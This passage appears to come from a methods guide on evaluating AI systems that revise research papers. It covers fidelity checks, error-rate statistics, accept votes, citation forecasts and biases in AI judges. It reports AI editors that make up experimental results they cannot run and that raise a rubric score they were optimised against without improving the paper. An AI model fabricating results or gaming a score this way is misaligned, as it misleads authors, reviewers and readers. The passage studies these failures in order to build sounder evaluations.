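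**2. Automatic comparison of numbers and citations.** A short program can count how often each number, citation and equation appears in each version and report any mismatch. Yang and Wang's program also checks headings, tables and references to figures, and treats "Fig. 1" and "Figure 1" as the same.

This step takes little effort and catches typing errors, but it misses many other changes. If an editor swaps the scores of two methods, both numbers still appear once. A program that looks only for digits will also miss a change from "two of the five datasets" to "all datasets". In the invented passage above, the only figure in digits is 3.1, which appears once in each version, so the program would report nothing.

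Two people who didn't build the system classify each change by type. They treat any change they disagree about as one that affects a claim.

| Type of change | Invented example | Needs an expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | "utilise" becomes "use" | No |
| Strength | "is associated with" becomes "causes" | Yes |
| Scope | "in English" disappears | Yes |
| Number or comparison | "nearly as fast" becomes "as fast" | Yes |
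| Method | "one run" becomes "repeated runs" | Yes |
| Credit | An idea from earlier work becomes "our idea" | Yes |
| Added or deleted content | A sentence about a failed experiment disappears | Yes |

A language model can do the first check, but a person should make the final judgment. The checker should preferably come from a different company than the model that edited the paper, since related models may share blind spots. Yang and Wang had an Anthropic model recheck 1,002 items that their main checker, an OpenAI model, had passed. It flagged 30 of them. One of the researchers examined those 30 and judged 13 faulty and one uncertain.

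**4. Someone who knows the work should check every change that touches a claim.** This step doesn't need blinding, so the checker should ideally be an author with the data and code at hand. A simple form has four answers: "as accurate as before", "more accurate", "less accurate" and "false or unsupported". The organisers should count corrections and errors separately, because fixing a mistake on page 3 doesn't make up for a false claim in the abstract.

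**5. Testing the checkers.** The organisers plant known errors in the revised versions, count how many the checkers find, and remove all the planted errors before anyone votes. They also give the expert a random sample of the changes classified as wording only, to see whether any altered a claim.

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. Yang and Wang's main checker rejected all 20 altered passages they planted, but it passed the 13 faulty items that the recheck exposed. A perfect score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that the checker catches every error.

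### Reporting the error rate

The most useful figure is the percentage of papers in which the AI system introduced at least one false or unsupported statement. An error rate per changed sentence looks much smaller and hides how often a whole paper ends up wrong. The rate needs a confidence interval, and the Wilson interval works here too. The organisers should print the rate next to the preference result, as in this invented example:

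> The revised version won 75% of votes (95% interval 71% to 79%). In 9 of 60 randomly chosen papers (15%, interval 8% to 26%), the AI system introduced at least one false or unsupported statement.

If the checkers found only 16 of 20 planted errors, they probably missed some real ones too. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones and each faulty paper has just one, a measured rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 15% / 0.8 = 19%.

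Finding no errors doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If a proportion p of papers contain an error, the chance of finding none in n papers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is known as the *rule of three*. The exact limits are almost the same unless the sample is small.

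| Papers checked, all without errors | 3 / n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 4.95% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

The first two rows match an audit in which one of the two researchers inspected 20 single-paragraph rewrites and 59 papers containing several rewrites, all of which had passed the automatic checks. The researcher found no faults, but up to 13.9% of such paragraphs and 4.95% of such papers could still be faulty. These limits assume that the researcher would have noticed every fault.

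The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, since the rate can't be below zero. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7 / n. If the check finds one faulty paper instead of none, the one-sided limit rises to about 4.7 / n, so showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 95 papers instead of 60.

### When the two results disagree

It is better to set separate requirements for the vote and the error rate in advance than to combine them in one score, because a combined score would let a system make up for false claims with nicer prose. The requirements could be a vote share whose interval lies above 60% and an error rate whose upper limit is below 5%. The system passes only if it meets both.

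Organisers can also report the share of *clean wins*, meaning pairs in which most raters preferred the revised version and the check found no false statement in it. If the revised version won 79 of 100 pairs and the check found false statements in 15 of the 100 revisions, there were between 64 and 79 clean wins, depending on how many of the 15 won. Organisers can get the exact number by matching the votes to the check results for each paper. If false statements are more common in the winning revisions than in the losing ones, raters may be rewarding the false statements.

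When a revision wins the vote but fails the check, the simplest repair is to restore the original text wherever the check found a problem. Raters then need to vote on the repaired version, because the false claims may have been part of what they liked. Someone should also reread the whole paper, since edits that are acceptable separately can conflict with one another. In Yang and Wang's study, about 4% of the papers that combined several approved paragraph edits failed when the checker read them as a whole.

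If people made the repairs, the second vote measures the AI system together with its human checkers. The report should say so and still give the error rate from before the repairs, because anyone who uses the system without checkers will get papers without those repairs.

**The revision passes the check but doesn't win the vote.** An editor that produces such revisions does no harm, but there is little reason to use it unless it has another benefit, such as shortening the paper. This result may be common among cautious editors. Yang and Wang measured how much the approved paragraph rewrites changed the scores of two AI models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. The scores changed by only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100 on average, and adding a single space changed them about half as much. No human raters compared those rewrites with the originals, so people may find the differences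 larger than the scores suggest.

The tolerable error rate depends on what happens to the revised paper next. A rate of 15% is far too high for a system that posts papers without review. It may be acceptable in a tool that suggests edits to authors, provided that they get a list of the changes to claims and approve each one. Asking them to reread the finished paper instead is much less safe, because readers in the study by Cole and colleagues missed 95% of the discrepancies in a report even though they were looking for them.

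## Comparing the vote with other judgements of quality

A revision can win the vote and pass the fidelity check but still be worse than what the authors would have written themselves. Raters may also prefer a revision when reviewers, who decide whether a conference publishes the paper, see no difference.

### Which version the revision has to beat

In APRES, raters compared the revised version with the original, so the 79% majority share shows only that this editing was better than none. *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets AI models a harder test, ReviseBench. A model gets a paper and its human reviewers' comments, and has to update both the text and the experiments. Luo and colleagues then compare its revision with the authors' camera-ready version, the final text prepared for publication. The models won less than 10% of the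 time.

The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether people or AI models picked the winners, so the figure may not come from human votes. Luo and colleagues published the paper in July 2026, and models released since then may do better.

They list three kinds of failure: incremental revision, unprofessional revision and potential data fabrication. Chen and colleagues saw related faults in older models, which made superficial edits, wrote wordy passages and used words such as "comprehensive" that inflated a paper's importance. Fabrication is the most serious. When a reviewer asks for a new experiment, a model that can't run it can still make up a result, and a rater who reads only the paper can't tell. In a test that allows new experiments, the fidelity check should therefore trace every new number to the saved output of a program that can be rerun.

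The APRES and ReviseBench results don't conflict, because both the task and the opponent differ.

| | APRES | ReviseBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may change | The text, but not the tables | The text and the experiments |
| What guides it | A rubric that predicts citations | Comments from human reviewers |
| What its version has to beat | The authors' unrevised text | The authors' final version |
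| Result | Won a majority on 79% of papers | Won less than 10% of the time |

One system could even produce both results. Suppose its revisions win 75% of votes against the originals and 10% against the authors' final versions. If preferences add up on the log-odds scale, the authors' final versions would beat the originals by

log(0.75 / 0.25) + log(0.90 / 0.10) = 1.10 + 2.20 = 3.30

which corresponds to 96% of votes. That is believable, since the final versions include whatever the reviewers persuaded the authors to add.

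Work on automatic revision suggests how much those additions matter. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can change a paper's code, run experiments and update the text. The researchers tested it on 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers, with five rounds of revision taking about nine hours per paper. By their count, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty (11%, interval 3% to 33%). An editor that can only reword a paper can't add a missing experiment, so its version will probably lose to one from authors who did.

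The AI-revised paper should be compared with the version that would exist without the AI system. That is the original if authors would otherwise submit the paper as it stands, the copy-edited version if they would otherwise pay a copy editor, and their own final version if the system is meant to replace their response to reviewers. Accepted papers usually exist in both submitted and published versions, so organisers should also report which one they used as the original.

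### Accept votes on edited abstracts

Authors want reviewers to accept their papers, so an accept vote seems closer to what matters to them than a preference does. Hazra and colleagues collected such votes on abstracts in a simulated conference.

In one study, 297 people each edited three abstracts, either the published ones or GPT-4o's versions, and half of each group was told the source. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted one randomly selected abstract of theirs.

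Three reviewers from a pool of 159 people, mostly graduate students, then judged each edited abstract. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the starting text, but they saw the published abstract alongside the edited one and knew which was which.

| Starting abstract | Editors told the source? | Edited abstracts | Accepted by most reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 225 | 73.0% |
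| Human-written | Yes | 219 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 225 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 222 | 77.3% |

Where editors didn't know the source, the abstracts that began as AI text did 2.4 percentage points worse. A simple 95% interval runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better, so the study can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. Acceptance was 6.8 points higher when editors were told that their text came from an AI, but the evidence for an effect is weak (p = 0.08).

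The same editors had rated the AI abstracts as more readable, but this did not lead to more acceptances. The advantage may have disappeared during editing, because people who didn't know the source changed the human-written abstracts more.

An "accept" in this study only means that a reviewer scored the edited abstract above 50 on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider showed whether the abstract did "adequate justice" to the research idea, with 50 meaning that it was as good as the published one. Many reviewers probably gave a high score because they thought the edited abstract did justice to the research, not because they thought it was better than the published one. If the scores did mean it was better, people who spent at most about 20 minutes on someone else's abstract improved nearly three-quarters of the abstracts they received from leading conferences. Reviewers also earned an extra $8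 if their score was close to the median of the three, which encouraged them to guess what the others would choose.

As a control, reviewers could also have judged unedited copies presented as edited ones. The share they accepted would have shown how much the question itself affected the results, and would have been the baseline for the other figures. The comparisons between groups are still fair because every group answered the same question.

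A more realistic test would show each reviewer one version of a whole paper and ask for a recommendation, but it would need far more papers. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 35% with 80% power takes about 1,400 papers in each group, whereas 47 pairs are enough to detect a 70% preference.

### Scores at real conferences

Real conferences provide much more data, but nobody assigned the AI assistance at random. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They called a text AI-assisted if software estimated from its word frequencies that a language model had written more than 15% of it.

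At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who wrote without AI gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.12 for other papers. This appears to be the opposite of the blind votes in APRES, but the difference may arise because people writing weaker papers use AI more. When one reviewer's score was set aside as a measure of quality, AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of papers scored 3 or lower and 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. Among accepted papers, the two averages were almost identical, at 6.48 and 6.47, although looking only at accepted papers would also hide any effect of AI assistance on acceptance.

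The software probably misses most of the light editing that a preference test evaluates. It classed only about 3% of papers at the latest ICLR in the data as AI-assisted, so papers that were only polished with a model are probably in the comparison group. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether editing a given paper helps or harms its chances.

### Citation forecasts

Citations are further removed from the vote than acceptance, and an unpublished revision has none. Zhao and colleagues therefore use rubric scores as a forecast. These scores correlate with citations across different papers, and they take a higher score after editing as a sign of greater impact. They also cite studies in which more readable papers received more citations.

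Neither kind of evidence shows that improving a paper's text raises its citations. Experienced research groups may write more clearly and also choose topics that more people work on, and an AI editor can imitate only their writing.

It is also hard to tell how good the forecast is. Zhao and colleagues predict "influential" citations, a count by the academic search engine Semantic Scholar that leaves out passing mentions. Their 26,707 papers average 2.07 of these. Guessing zero for every paper would therefore give an average error of 2.07, compared with 1.92 for the best rubric. If the test papers were like the rest, the forecast was hardly better than guessing zero.

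But the published figures are inconsistent. Citation counts can't be negative, so guessing the average for every paper can't give an average error of more than twice that average, or about 4.1. Zhao and colleagues report an error of 5.3 for this method. Either the test papers had far more citations than the others, or the two figures measure different things.

A direct test would ask authors to volunteer papers, have the AI system edit a random half before publication, and compare the two halves' citations a year later. If papers averaged two citations with a standard deviation of six, detecting a 20% increase would take about 3,500 papers in each half.

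### Scores that the editor was trying to raise

Zhao and colleagues also use the rubric to measure whether a revision worked. The table gives the average gains with OpenAI's o3, in points on the rubric's 0-to-10 scale, for papers that the original conference reviewers had rated high, middling or low.

| What the AI editor used | Clear accepts | Borderline papers | Clear rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
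| Rubric and repeated search | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Repeated search, without the rubric | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Rubric, without repeated search | 1.13 | 1.46 | 1.34 |

The o3 figures fit Zhao and colleagues' expectation that editing would help borderline papers more than clear rejects, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, clear rejects gained more (3.34) than borderline papers (2.86). Clear accepts may have gained least because they had less to fix, or because they were already near the top of the scale.

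These gains can't confirm that the papers improved, because the editor was working towards the same score and could have raised it without making the papers better. The middle row is somewhat better evidence, because in those runs the editor received only a general instruction to increase the paper's potential impact. For borderline papers, that instruction accounts for 1.24 of the 3.33 points gained. The other 2.09 points appeared only when the editor could read the scoring criteria.

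Luck can also raise the score, because the system scores each new version and keeps the best. If scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the editor writes 120 versions that are no better than the original, the highest score will be about 1.3 points above the average. This effect is probably smaller in APRES, since the score averages more than 60 questions and the versions build on one another. Scoring the final version again from scratch would remove the effect and take very little compute.

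A fresh score comes from the same judge, so it would not remove the effect of changes the editor made only to please that judge. Zhao and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to citation counts, but it also applies to their rubric, since the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Other teams evaluate revisions with measures that did not guide the editing. In the baseline revision methods of *Science or Slop?* (2026), the editor never sees the scores, the formulas behind them or the human-written papers used for reference. In AppliedScientist, an AI reviewer both guides the revisions and scores them, so Vats and colleagues had a different one, Stanford Reviewer, score the main series of revisions without showing its reviews to the system. Its scores also rose, so the gains are not specific to one reviewer, but two AI reviewers may have similar preferences.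 On a set of 650 ICLR papers, Stanford Reviewer's scores correlated at only 0.51 with the average human rating.

### Confident wording and AI reviewers

An experiment from October 2026 found a preference that AI reviewers share. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write two new versions of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. They told the model to make one version sound more confident and the other more cautious, without changing the evidence or the scope of any claim. Six AI models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

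| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Only the confident version reached the acceptance threshold | Only the cautious version did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
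| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models favoured the confident version. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly every paper far above the threshold. In a similar experiment, how native the English sounded made little difference to the scores.

The effect comes mostly from the low scores of the cautious versions, which contain 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. An AI editor would therefore gain little with most of these judges by removing the few hedges in a typical paper, and it could lose points by adding honest qualifications.

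Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the effect a bias because the research is the same in both versions. That is fair if the hedges carry no information, but a reader who sees "may" and "appears" every few sentences could reasonably conclude that the evidence is weaker. The researchers checked the content with software that compares the meaning of passages, and the rewrites scored close to the maximum. This test is more lenient than checking the fidelity of every changed claim. Yang and Wang's pilot showed that whole-paper rewrites often fail that stricter check.

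Confident writing affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores more than any other reviewer's. Yet its scores for the original papers were the closest to those of human reviewers, and agreed with them slightly better than the human reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835). An AI judge can therefore agree with people and still be influenced by style. People may reward confidence too, and the model could have learned this from them. Human reviewers didn't score the rewrites, so the experiment can't show whether they do.

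### Whether AI judges favour AI-written text

AI judges can't fairly compare a revised paper with its original if they prefer text because a model wrote it. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models rated their own text higher. In *LLM-REVal*, the AI judges favoured AI-written papers, though the human judges did not.

The conference data give only weak evidence that reviewers who use AI favour AI-assisted papers. These reviewers gave higher scores than those who didn't use AI, by 0.25 points for ordinary papers and by 0.63 for AI-assisted ones, so AI-assisted papers got an extra 0.38 points. But when Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review of the same paper, for the 10,945 papers that had both, the extra shrank to 0.10 points (p = 0.06). Among accepted papers, there was no significant extra.

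They conclude that reviewers who use AI are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o, now an old model, were even more lenient. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Such a judge is nearly useless for comparing an original with its revision, since both would usually get the same score.

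This evidence doesn't show that AI judges would be unbiased in a preference test. The reviewers in the conference data were people using AI, who may have corrected its preferences, and they scored papers one at a time. Organisers can test an AI judge directly on pairs of revisions that human raters like equally, where a human copy editor and an AI have each revised the same original. If the judge usually picks the AI's revision, it is biased towards AI revisions.

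Different AI judges can also reach opposite verdicts. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote 40 papers and then revised them using comments from AI reviewers. Three AI judges compared the drafts with the revisions on several criteria. The table shows their choices for papers written by one system, ARIS, and revised using comments from a reviewer in AI Scientist-v2. The remaining answers were ties.

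| AI judge | Quality of the literature review | Clarity of writing | Scientific depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Revision 85%, draft 0% | Revision 23%, draft 15% | Revision 90%, draft 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revision 15%, draft 65% | Revision 8%, draft 75% | Revision 73%, draft 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Revision 38%, draft 38% | Revision 13%, draft 73% | Revision 68%, draft 3% |

For the literature review, a team that used only Claude as a judge would conclude that revision helped a great deal, while a team that used only GPT would conclude that it did harm. For scientific depth, all three judges preferred the revisions. GPT and Qwen rated most of the revisions as deeper but less clear, so even a single judge's verdict depends on the question. Organisers who use AI judges should choose models from several companies and report the results for each model separately.

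### Matching the measures paper by paper

Revised versions can do better on average on two measures even if the measures rank individual revisions differently. To check whether the rankings agree, organisers have to apply both measures to the same papers and match the results. Zhao and colleagues report the rubric gains and the votes separately, so readers can't tell whether the revisions that gained most on the rubric also won the most votes.

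Such a match will look weak even when both measures are sound, because three votes say little about one paper. With the kappa of 0.14 calculated earlier, a rubric that perfectly predicted the opinion of a very large panel would have a correlation with the three-rater vote shares of only

√[3 × 0.143 / (1 + 2 × 0.143)] = 0.58

An observed correlation of 0.3 would therefore be about half the maximum possible. A correlation near zero over several hundred papers would suggest that the rubric measures different qualities from those the raters prefer.

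Each measure captures something that the others miss, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vote | Which version raters like better | Raters may reward length, confidence or polish, and they miss false claims; beating a weak opponent is easy |
| Accept vote | Whether reviewers think the paper is good enough | The research matters more than the prose, so small effects need thousands of papers; the wording of the question can raise the share |
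| Comprehension test | What readers learn, and how long it takes them | The questions may favour what one version emphasises; readers can understand a false claim perfectly |
| Error count | How many papers the editing made less accurate | Checkers miss errors; an editor that changes nothing gets a perfect result |
| Citation forecast | How closely a paper resembles those that others cited | The link may come from the topic or the research group; an editor can raise the forecast without raising citations |
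| AI judge's score | What one model favours, quickly and cheaply | Models disagree and respond to confident wording; the score is weak evidence if the editor was trying to raise it |
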